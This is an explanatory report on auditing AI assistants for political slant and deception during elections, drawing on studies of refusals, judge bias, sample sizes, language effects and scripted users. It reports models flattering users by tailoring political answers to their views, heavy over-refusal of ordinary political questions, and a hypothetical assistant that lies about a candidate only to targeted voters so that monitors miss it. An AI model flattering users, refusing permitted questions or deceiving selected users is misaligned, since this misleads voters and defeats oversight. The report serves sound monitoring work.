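Refusals are the easiest thing to score. AI Watchman asks a model to repeat one of 3,121 Wikipedia passages. Repeating a passage requires no judgment and the passages are encyclopedic in style, so a refusal is probably due to the subject. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek refused often on topics that are sensitive in China, and OpenAI's systems did not. This method can't detect an assistant that answers but misleads.

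Bruinsma and colleagues sorted whole texts into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The first five count as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and the average is the model's position on the proposal. For the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its position was therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46.

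An average like this can mislead, because a model that writes 37 glowing texts and 37 hostile ones scores zero, the same as a model that writes 74 balanced ones. The monitor should publish the full distribution of scores.

#### Paired topics

A single answer is hard to judge, so a monitor can extend the comparison between Holt and the opponent to other pairs of similar subjects on opposite political sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and the right to bear arms. They asked a model to argue for and against each subject, using the same wording for both subjects in a pair.

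When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a general attack and offered a narrower critique that mostly blamed extremists and particular governments. Each answer is defensible alone, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing them.

The researchers give each model two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge checks both answers in a pair for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. They need both scores because an assistant could look perfectly balanced by hedging on everything, or perfectly helpful by writing whatever propaganda the user requested.

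| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Two versions of Grok have the best and worst sentiment scores in the table, so one version's result is weak evidence of how the next will score.

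The helpfulness score is an average over all answers, so a model that scores 100% on left-wing requests and 60% on right-wing ones gets 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% on both. A monitor should therefore report a separate score for each side.

Pairing also assumes that the two subjects deserve the same treatment. If Holt voted to keep the hospital open and the opponent voted to close it, equally flattering answers about both would mislead voters who care about the hospital. The method works best for comparing tone, length and willingness to help, and worst where the facts about the two subjects differ.

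#### When the judge has the same fault

Monitors use language models as judges because 150,000 answers are too many for people to read. Bruinsma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify texts from six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores in the table above come from GPT-5.5, which graded its own answers as well as the other models' answers.

A judge that shares the slant it is supposed to find will tend to rate slanted answers as normal. For example, suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are slanted, and they slant in opposite directions. If the judge shares Assistant A's slant, it might catch only 20 of A's slanted answers but 80 of Assistant B's. The monitor would then report 2% for A and 8% for B, so B would look four times as slanted as A even though the true rate for both is 10%.

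Phan and colleagues acknowledge that judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, but they report that other leading models used as judges ranked the assistants in the same order. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 simply favoured itself, though all the judges could still share a fault.

The remedy is to have people score a random sample without knowing which assistant wrote each answer. The sample must include both answers the judge passed and answers it flagged. If people checked only the flagged answers in the example, they would confirm those flags and never see the 80 slanted answers from Assistant A that the judge missed. Bruinsma and colleagues prepared a sample of 540 texts for two human coders, but the coding was unfinished when they published, so their results depend on Gemini's judgment.

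### Decide what counts as a change

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers about candidates are normally slanted, through ordinary error. How many answers does a monitor need to notice that this has doubled to 10%? The usual formula for comparing two rates is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here n is the number of answers needed in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a monitor will raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of noticing the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, this gives

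n = [1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708]² / 0.05² = 1.086 / 0.0025 ≈ 435.

The monitor therefore needs about 435 answers from each assistant before the change and another 435 after it. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,200 from each assistant in each period.

These answers should also cover many questions, because repeating one question 435 times provides a lot of information, but only about that question. AI Watchman's 52 categories contain an average of 60 passages each. With 60 independent answers per period, a rate of 5% would have to rise to about 22% for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

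Detecting a large change takes far fewer answers. Suppose a monitor asks about Holt's vote 20 times a day and raises an alarm when four or more answers are slanted. At the normal rate of 5%, this happens on fewer than 2% of days. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm on a given day is still only 13%. If Assistant A starts lying half the time, the chance is 99.9%. Frequent lying is therefore easy to catch within a day if the question is on the list, but a provider that lied only occasionally could go undetected for weeks.

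#### Too many alarms

A monitor that tests many questions raises too many false alarms. If it tests 12,606 questions every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will raise an average of 12,606 × 0.05, or about 630, false alarms a day for each assistant. For 12 assistants, that is more than 7,500 a day, and one real alarm about Holt would be very hard to pick out among them.

There are several ways to reduce the number, each with its own cost.

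The strictest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a question raises an alarm only if chance would produce such a result about four times in a million. Each assistant's risk of any false alarm is then at most 5% a day, but detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 1,650 answers per period instead of 435. Hagar used Holm's correction, which is less strict, on seven main comparisons. It tests the result least likely to be due to chance against 5% divided by seven, the next against 5% divided by six, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold.

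Another way to reduce false alarms is to test again with fresh answers. Of 630 false alarms, about 32 would recur in a second test, and one or two of those would recur in a third. The monitor has to compare the new answers with saved ones that it did not use in the earlier tests, or the same chance fluctuation could set off the alarm again. Retesting takes more time and misses more real changes. A real doubling has an 80% chance of setting off the alarm in each test, so it does so in all three only about half the time.

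The monitor can also test whole topics. With 52 topics, it would raise two or three false alarms per round on average. But a lie confined to one question barely changes the average for its topic. If the question about Holt's vote is one of 200 about candidates and Assistant A starts lying every time it answers it, the share of slanted answers in that topic rises only from 5% to about 5.5%.

A sensible compromise is to choose perhaps 20 questions on which a lie would do the most harm, test each of them daily, and test everything else by topic. The monitor's operators should write down the list and the alarm threshold before they see any answers. Otherwise they can always find something alarming among thousands of results.

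### Compare each assistant with its past

Cen and colleagues tracked changes by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with updates that providers had announced, but others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. Cen and colleagues think providers may have made some of the changes in response to debates or scandals, but they could not trace the causes.

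AI Watchman found two such changes in 2025. In August, during heavy fighting in Gaza, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends the drugs by post. According to Metaxa and Engler, the second change ended within a week.

The timing of these changes is a reason to investigate whether OpenAI was reacting to the news, but showing that it was would take other kinds of evidence. Dai and colleagues say only that the first change was "perhaps related" to concerns about the war, and they offer both changes as starting points for further investigation. Metaxa, who worked on both publications, is more careful in the later one. Metaxa and Engler write that refusals about Israel "may have" risen substantially, and they add that such data can't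 prove a causal link.

Vasilyev's month of daily questions shows how little users may be able to see when an assistant changes. It recorded two changes besides the episode with Claude Opus 5. On six days in September, and only on those days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date when asked how recent its knowledge was, wrote longer comments, and rated proposed reforms as less contested. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot. The most visible difference was a renamed option, but from that day the chatbot's scores were milder and its confidence was about a point lower on a five-point scale.

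After the move, the gap between Mistral's scores for presidential actions and those of the other chatbots shrank by 40%. Someone who compared the chatbots only with one another would have thought Mistral had improved, but they could know only that it had become more typical.

Monitors should also keep a log of announced changes to the assistants. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. Many answers about registration and polling places may have changed as a result, and a monitor without a log could have raised an alarm about an improvement.

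### Compare providers, and add an outside standard

Comparing providers works well for identifying a model that differs from the others, as the Swedish study shows. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions on the 107 proposals, while ChatGPT's model was more often neutral. Grok differed most, particularly on migration, crime and gender. On a third legal gender, its position was −0.46, while the other five averaged +0.83. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's differences with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own political views.

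But a model can differ from the others without being slanted. Four of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties completely opposed a third legal gender, including the Social Democrats, who were the closest party overall to all six models. Grok was closer to these parties on this proposal than the other five models were. The comparison showed that Grok differed from the other models, but not which model, if any, gave a fair account. The study also found no clear preference for any party, since no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons.

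A little algebra shows why comparison can't find a shared slant. Suppose that each assistant rates how strongly Holt supported the hospital. Let t be the rating that the evidence supports, s a slant that all the assistants share, and dᵢ the extra slant of assistant i. Ignoring random variation, its rating is

xᵢ = t + s + dᵢ.

The difference between assistants i and j is

xᵢ − xⱼ = dᵢ − dⱼ.

The shared slant s has cancelled out. If t is 80, s is −10 and only Assistant A has an extra slant, of −30, then A gives Holt 40 and all the others give 70. The monitor detects that A is 30 points below the rest, but not that every assistant took off 10 points.

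Vasilyev's results raise this difficulty. All five chatbot configurations rated the actions of the Obama administration highest on average (+2.65), followed by those of Biden (+2.04), the first Trump administration (−0.67) and the second (−2.95). Two different configurations gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time. Vasilyev notes that robust ratings are not necessarily correct. The configurations would agree this closely if the ratings were right, but also if all the models had learned the same political slant.

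To separate t from s, the monitor needs evidence that does not come from current assistants. Primary documents are the best choice for facts. The council's minutes show how Holt voted, and official websites give registration deadlines. In a test by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Comparing the two assistants would not have revealed a fault they shared.

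The monitor can also use documents to detect omissions. Before questioning the assistants, it lists the facts that a fair answer should contain, such as Holt's vote and the reasons Holt gave for it, then counts how many each assistant includes. An assistant that leaves out the vote fails, even if all the others leave it out too.

Expert answers help when no document settles a question. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) includes a separate ground-truthing step in its evaluation of AI answers about US elections. Experts can be biased too, so the people running a monitor should recruit them from different political sides and have them write their answers before seeing the assistants'.

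Comparing assistants' current answers with stored older ones can reveal a new shared slant. If the evidence about an endogenous question hasn't changed, t is constant, so if all the assistants shift together, s must have changed. This would work even if a government had ordered every provider to change its answers on the same day. It can't reveal a slant that predates the archive, which is a good reason to start the archive well before an election.

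A monitor can also give assistants articles whose political balance it has set in advance. Hagar's experiment supplied nine articles per question, three each from the left, centre and right, plus a tenth that made a false claim. Hagar scored the first three articles that each model cited, from −1 if all leaned left to +1 if all leaned right. When the models had no information about the user, all six leaned left, with scores between −0.10 and −0.36. A score of −0.36 is roughly equivalent to citing one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the three. The models came from two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, and comparing them only with each other would have shown how far each leaned relative to the others, but not that they all leaned left.

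Even here the standard is open to dispute. The political labels came from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, and the left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better. Hagar published the 50 articles, so another assessor could read them and judge.

### Publish while it still matters

The 2024 election study covers the months before the vote, but the paper is dated September 2025. Bruinsma and colleagues presented their work at a conference in Boston the week before Sweden voted, and the university announced it publicly more than five weeks after the election. Both studies are valuable to researchers, but they came out too late to protect many voters from a lie.

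Other projects have published faster. AI Watchman posts its results on a public website, Voting Monitor published daily measurements during the midterm campaign, and Innovating for the Public Good released an interim report on 151,872 answers eight days before the election. Speed makes mistakes more likely, so the people running a monitor should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. They could repeat the question that day, have two people check the answers against the documents, save copies, and only then ask the provider for an explanation. A provider that hears about the alarm earlier may change the assistant before anyone else can repeat the test.

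The published report should contain the raw answers, the scoring instructions and the number of tests the monitor ran, including those that found nothing. It should leave out some of the questions until after the election, because a provider that knows the whole list can correct its answers to those questions without changing its other answers.

Publishing can also protect people who never read the report. AlgorithmWatch says its research on German-language election answers led to substantially more reliable safeguards in Copilot. Such a fix reaches everyone who asks the question afterwards, including people who use only one assistant and never check its answers. But the provider must be willing to make it, which is likely after an honest mistake and much less likely if the provider added the slant on purpose.

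## Test whether answers depend on who is asking

Most of the monitors described so far ask every question through an API or a blank account, so the assistant has no saved preferences or past conversations to draw on. Suppose Assistant A lies about Holt only to people whose conversations suggest they are undecided voters in Holt's state. A monitor using blank accounts could ask about the hospital vote every day until the election and get the truth every time.

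### What a blank account leaves out

Most large assistants now keep a memory of their users. Metaxa and Engler trace this to 2024, when OpenAI added the feature to ChatGPT, and list Anthropic, Mistral, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that followed. The memory can include a person's name, job, location, preferences, earlier chats and files from their computer.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste set prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They also sent the prompts to the same models through an API. The models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in real accounts when asked to recommend five companies. On one multiple-choice medical question, the real accounts produced all four possible answers,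 including some that never came up through the API.

The study shows that a blank request can be a poor guide to what users see, though it used older models and the researchers chose exam questions on which the answers already varied. A different list of companies also isn't a slant.

Personalisation is only part of the difference. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and APIs, with memory switched off. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Providers don't reveal exactly which version of a model they use in an app, so the gap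 may partly reflect different versions.

The sources can differ too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that apps and APIs displayed different websites and different mixes of source types.

### The language of the question

Language is the easiest of these characteristics to test, and it can determine whether a user gets any answer. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, found that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine had the information. The refusal rate was 90% in Russian and 19% in English (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*), so someone testing in English would have seen Bard answer most of the time.

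Those two figures are out of date because Google has replaced Bard with Gemini, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Putin questions on a current version. The underlying problem outlasted Bard, since Urman and Makhortykh later found that Gemini withheld more political information than Google had confirmed. For people inside Russia, location now matters more than language. dev.ua's *It seems that Google has completely blocked access to Gemini* reports that Gemini stopped working there on 14 August 2026.

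Refusals also varied by language in Microsoft's Copilot, for a different reason. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the European Parliament election in English but only 23% in Greek. Microsoft had introduced the block as a safeguard against election misinformation, so Greek speakers got less protection. When the researchers repeated 50 of the questions three months later, they discovered by chance that the rate in English had dropped from 90% to 30%.

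An assistant may also repeat propaganda in one language but not in another. Euronews (2026) describes a Policy Genome study that tested six assistants with seven questions about Russian propaganda claims. The study's author writes in the Kyiv Independent that Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the same questions in English (probably six of the seven questions in each case). Respublica describes another test in which YandexGPT refused more often in Russian (27%) than in foreign languages, so the pattern may depend on the questions or the product.

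The largest study suggests that comparing providers in one language can miss most of this variation. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, a model wrote passages for a position, against it and neutral on it, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, and the choice of model for only 12%. The pattern across languages was similar for different models, so a Greek speaker who switches assistants may find the same tilt.

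No language leaned one way on every topic, so a monitor can't correct its English results with a fixed adjustment. However, 88% of the total variation came from differences between individual prompts, and all the models received the same translations. Some of the apparent effect of language could therefore come from the wording of those translations.

Some results hardly depend on language. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources about equally often in the five languages it tested.

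### An experiment with political identities

Timoneda's experiment tested whether models treat people differently because of their politics. It used scripted users, who are invented people whose messages are written in advance. Each script opened with seven messages that revealed the person's views through small talk about topics like the next election. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

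The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. For the first three, the user's identity had five levels, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Pizza had three levels and Nazism had two (sympathetic and neutral). Each topic also had a user who revealed nothing about themselves, as a blank account would. This made 25 combinations of topic and user, and 50 conversations per combination on each of six models gave 7,500 in total.

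Because Timoneda assigned the identities at random, differences between the answers users received on a topic can be attributed to what they had said about themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified all the answers and scored the positions from 0 to 10. Both were among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

Timoneda treated refusal as an outcome in order to see whether a model refused some people more than others. An answer that set out both sides without choosing counted as a refusal, though many tests would score it as a moderate opinion.

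Timoneda calls the six models "deployed systems" but tested none of them as a consumer product. Timoneda accessed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 through their developers' APIs and ran Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash locally. The results are therefore for models without the memory, hidden instructions and search tools of the apps. Gemma is also a separate model from Gemini, so its results are weak evidence about Google's main assistant.

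#### What the models said about abortion

On this scale, 0 means that abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 that it should be legal in all cases. The last column shows the lowest and highest average positions among the five kinds of user, excluding refusals.

| Model | Refused overall | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Range of average positions |
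|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | Moderate |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and adapted its answers to their politics. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude refused 97% of the time when the user wasn't strongly conservative. When it did answer, it took a liberal position in some conversations and a conservative one in others.

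DeepSeek seldom took a position. When it did, it told strongly conservative users that abortion should be illegal in almost every case and gave everyone else liberal answers. Grok's answers were restrictive on average even for liberal users, and Mistral's answers favoured legal abortion even for conservative users. The positions of these three models are less certain because most of their answers were refusals.

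A monitor with blank accounts would have missed nearly all of this. When a user who had revealed nothing asked the question once, every model except GPT-5.5 refused at least 98% of the time, so the monitor would have reported five neutral, almost identical models. Some of the difference comes from pressing for an answer, so a monitor should ask follow-up questions as well as vary the user's identity.

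Some models had also taken sides before they were asked the direct question. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final statement of their views averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, but it then refused most of the direct questions. A monitor that scores only the answer to its set question would count the conversations with refusals as neutral.

Results on one topic did not predict those on another. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek refused only 35% of the time, and its average position ranged from 1.7 with strong opponents of independence to 9.8 with strong supporters. Grok took a position in 56% of its answers to strong opponents and 5% of its answers to strong supporters.

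#### Where the models held firm

Every model condemned Nazism, whether or not the user sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers almost the same answer, with averages less than 0.2 points apart on the ten-point scale. Gemma stayed close to the scientific consensus when it answered, but it refused to answer sceptics about half the time.

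Grok was the exception, scoring 9.6 for agreement with the consensus when the user had revealed nothing and 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. A smaller test on vaccine safety showed the same pattern.

All six models adapted to users' tastes in pizza, so the ones that didn't change their answers on climate change were capable of adapting to users. That is encouraging for a question such as how Holt voted, which also has a documented answer. But models are trained on a great deal of text about climate change and Nazism, and the experiment didn't test obscure local facts.

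What a user says about one subject can also affect answers on another. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Among the answers in which Grok took a position, it replied with a bare "Yes" 35% of the time to strongly conservative users and never to liberal ones. No other model's answers on guns followed the user's view of abortion. Grok's result is less certain than the other effects because it was not statistically significant when Claude was the only judge.

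#### Two versions with similar averages

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. If a refusal counts as a 5, the average position was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. A monitor tracking only this average would have reported a small move towards restriction, although the answers to each kind of user changed far more.

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
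|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users but still gave conservative users restrictive answers. It also answered conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did.

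This didn't show in the average because 650 of Grok 3's 750 answers were refusals, which counted as 5, and its very liberal and very conservative answers partly cancelled out. A monitor should therefore report how often an assistant takes a position with each kind of user, and what that position is.

Some of these groups are tiny. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations.

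### Tell flattery from deception

An assistant that changes its answer to suit the user may just be flattering them. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models wrote more deferentially and agreeably when they had access to stored memories of the user, whatever the user's background. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) looked at a political form of this, in which a model's explanations mirror the user's perspective.

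Flattery can leave people with false beliefs, but those beliefs depend on what they already thought. Coordinated deception pushes people towards what the provider wants them to think. A monitor can begin to separate the two by having scripted users with opposite views question an assistant. Let x₁ and x₂ be the assistant's average answers to the two sides. Half the gap, (x₁ − x₂)/2, measures how far its answers shift towards each user's view. The midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is its position once those shifts cancel out.

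On abortion, GPT-5.5's averages at the two ends were 8.4 and 4.8, so half the gap is 1.8 and the midpoint is 6.6. Grok 4.3's averages were about 4.1 and 0.1, so half the gap is 2.0 and the midpoint is 2.1. The two models flattered users to about the same degree, but their midpoints were 4.5 points apart. The council's minutes provide a correct score to compare with the midpoint for Holt's vote, but no such score exists for abortion.

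This calculation misses a lie told only to undecided voters, because that lie changes neither x₁ nor x₂, so the monitor needs to include undecided users as well.

If Assistant A tells only Holt's opponents that Holt voted for the closure, the monitor can't tell whether this is flattery or deception. The monitor should then pose as one of Holt's supporters and ask about the rival candidate's record. An assistant that was only flattering users would invent something damaging about the rival too. If Assistant A invents damaging claims only about Holt, it is biased against Holt, but showing that the provider intended the bias requires other evidence.

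### How many profiles a monitor needs

A test profile is a user, scripted or real, with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose that a slant reaches a fraction s of user types. One randomly drawn profile misses it with probability 1 − s, so m independent profiles all miss it with probability (1 − s)^m. The chance that at least one of them is in the affected group is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 1%, 100 profiles give a 63% chance and 300 give a 95% chance. In general, a monitor needs about 3/s profiles for a 95% chance, so a slant that reaches one user type in 1,000 requires about 3,000 profiles.

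Detection is harder than this, because a monitor may include an affected profile and still miss the slant. Suppose only half the answers to affected users are slanted and the monitor's scoring catches 80% of those. If every profile asks once, each has a 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% chance of revealing the slant. The 300 profiles then give a 70% chance of detection instead of 95%, and getting back to 95% takes about 750 profiles.

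Ordinary errors make the deception harder to detect. If 5% of answers about Holt are wrong by accident, 300 profiles that each ask once will get about 15 wrong answers. About three profiles will be in the affected group, and nothing distinguishes their wrong answers from the others.

The monitor therefore has to question each profile repeatedly. If it uses the same threshold as for daily alarms, four or more wrong answers out of 20, it will flag about five unaffected profiles by chance, along with about three affected ones. Repeating the question another 20 times for each of those eight will clear nearly all the false alarms. This takes about 6,160 answers for one question about one candidate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited their testing of apps to 150 queries every three hours, and at that pace the procedure would take five days.

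The formula also assumes that the profiles vary in whatever triggers the slant. If they all appear to be in the same state, they won't reveal a lie told only in another state, however many there are. Covering more characteristics multiplies the combinations. Five political identities, ten languages and 20 regions make 1,000 user types, and a slant confined to one type has an s of 0.1% if all types are equally common. Also, 300 profiles don't count as 300 independent draws if the monitor made them from a handful of templates.

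Drawing profiles at random makes sense when nobody knows who is at risk, but a monitor can often guess. In Holt's case, undecided voters in the state are the obvious group to test. If the lie reaches a third of them, ten profiles drawn from that group have a 98% chance of including someone affected.

### Scripted users and volunteers

Scripted users expose nobody's private data, and a monitor can change one characteristic at a time to see its effect. But they take a lot of work, since each of Timoneda's users needed seven messages before the first question. Putting views into an assistant's memory can take longer. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave two ChatGPT accounts different political personas, and in one case needed eight prompts before ChatGPT stored the view they wanted.

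Simulated users may also be unrealistic. Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated users by giving a model randomly chosen past chats, past chats relevant to the question, or a written description of a person. The model's recommendations varied less than those real users received when it was given either kind of past chat, and tended to vary more when it was given a written description. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that researchers calibrate their scripts with real users' answers.

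Those answers have to come from volunteers, who paste a set question into their own accounts and donate the result. Their accounts contain real memories and habits, including some that nobody writing a script would have thought of. But Wang, Ho and Koyejo had to limit their survey to 13 prompts, even though they paid volunteers $12 an hour, because more people dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests. A monitor therefore could not ask each volunteer the same question 20 times a day.

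Volunteers are also unlikely to resemble all users. The 800 in that study were Americans from an online survey site, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A political monitor would probably attract people who follow politics, but the people most exposed to a lie about Holt may be those who don't. If the affected voters make up 1% of users but only 0.2% of volunteers, the monitor needs about 1,500 volunteers, rather than 300, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected voter.

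Donation also puts privacy at risk. An answer can mention a volunteer's illness, job or religion because the assistant has stored it, even if the question was unrelated. To find out why two volunteers got different answers, a monitor may need their memories or past chats, which can contain details about other people too. It should collect only the answers at first, let volunteers remove personal details before sending them, and ask for more only when an answer looks suspicious. Wang, Ho and Koyejo would like companies to supply anonymised or synthetic user profiles instead, but a monitor would then depend on the companies it was checking.

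The two methods work best together. Suppose three volunteers from the same county report that Assistant A told them Holt voted for the closure. The monitor can script pairs of users who differ only in their county, and other pairs who differ only in their politics, and have each ask about the vote many times. If only the users in that county get the false answer, the monitor knows who is affected and can show others how to reproduce the result.

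## Establish whether a slant is deliberate

A monitor that can reproduce Assistant A's false answer about Holt still has to find out whether an instruction, a bad website or a plain error produced it. Assistants make so many errors that a deliberate slant would be easy to mistake for one, so anyone who wants to accuse a provider must first rule out the innocent explanations.

### The errors that would hide a lie

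The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, followed up a BBC study with one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news. For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue with accuracy, sourcing, missing context or the line between opinion and fact. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. Providers have since replaced their models, so these figures are a baseline for 2025 but a poor guide to current products.

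Two American studies from 2026 give very different failure rates, mostly because they define failure differently. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 3,136 prompts put to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, reports that 90% of answers about the midterm elections were flawed. An answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so about 54% failed without a factual error.

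The other study, by de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six models how to vote in ten states. An answer counted as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. It counted as outdated if it presented old rules as current, and as inaccurate if it contradicted official sources or invented a requirement. Of the answers in English, 29% fell into at least one of these categories.

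| Study | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Forum AI, elections | Factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |
| The Star, on the same test | Factual error only | 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate only | 12% |

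None of these rates measures deception. Forum AI's rate also depends on AI judges, which matched the consensus of its human experts 86% of the time. That 14% disagreement rate is probably far larger than the share of answers that any provider has slanted on purpose. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the underlying data.

Across all the subjects that Forum AI tested, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's contained a factual error. On at least 32% of the prompts, then, Claude made an error and ChatGPT did not. With error rates this high, anyone who compares assistants will find disagreements constantly, and ordinary mistakes can explain most of them without a conspiracy.

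Ordinary errors can look coordinated. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes about childcare costs that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, although they are competitors and none has an obvious stake in the subject.

De la Fuente and colleagues found an error that could have led some Arizonans to lose their votes. Voters whose signatures officials couldn't match had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models said five business days, which for a Tuesday election is two days too late. Comparing assistants would have made the wrong date look well supported, and anyone who knew the right one might have suspected a scheme. The models were probably repeating the old rule, which a temporary law had replaced with a shorter deadline.

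It is just as hard to tell whether an omission is deliberate. Utah's postal ballots ask for a four-digit identification number, but if a voter leaves it blank, officials can use the signature instead. When the researchers asked directly about the number, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, they referred nine times to the number and only four times to the fallback. So an assistant may be doing nothing unusual if it leaves Holt's vote out of a general profile but reports it to anyone who asks.

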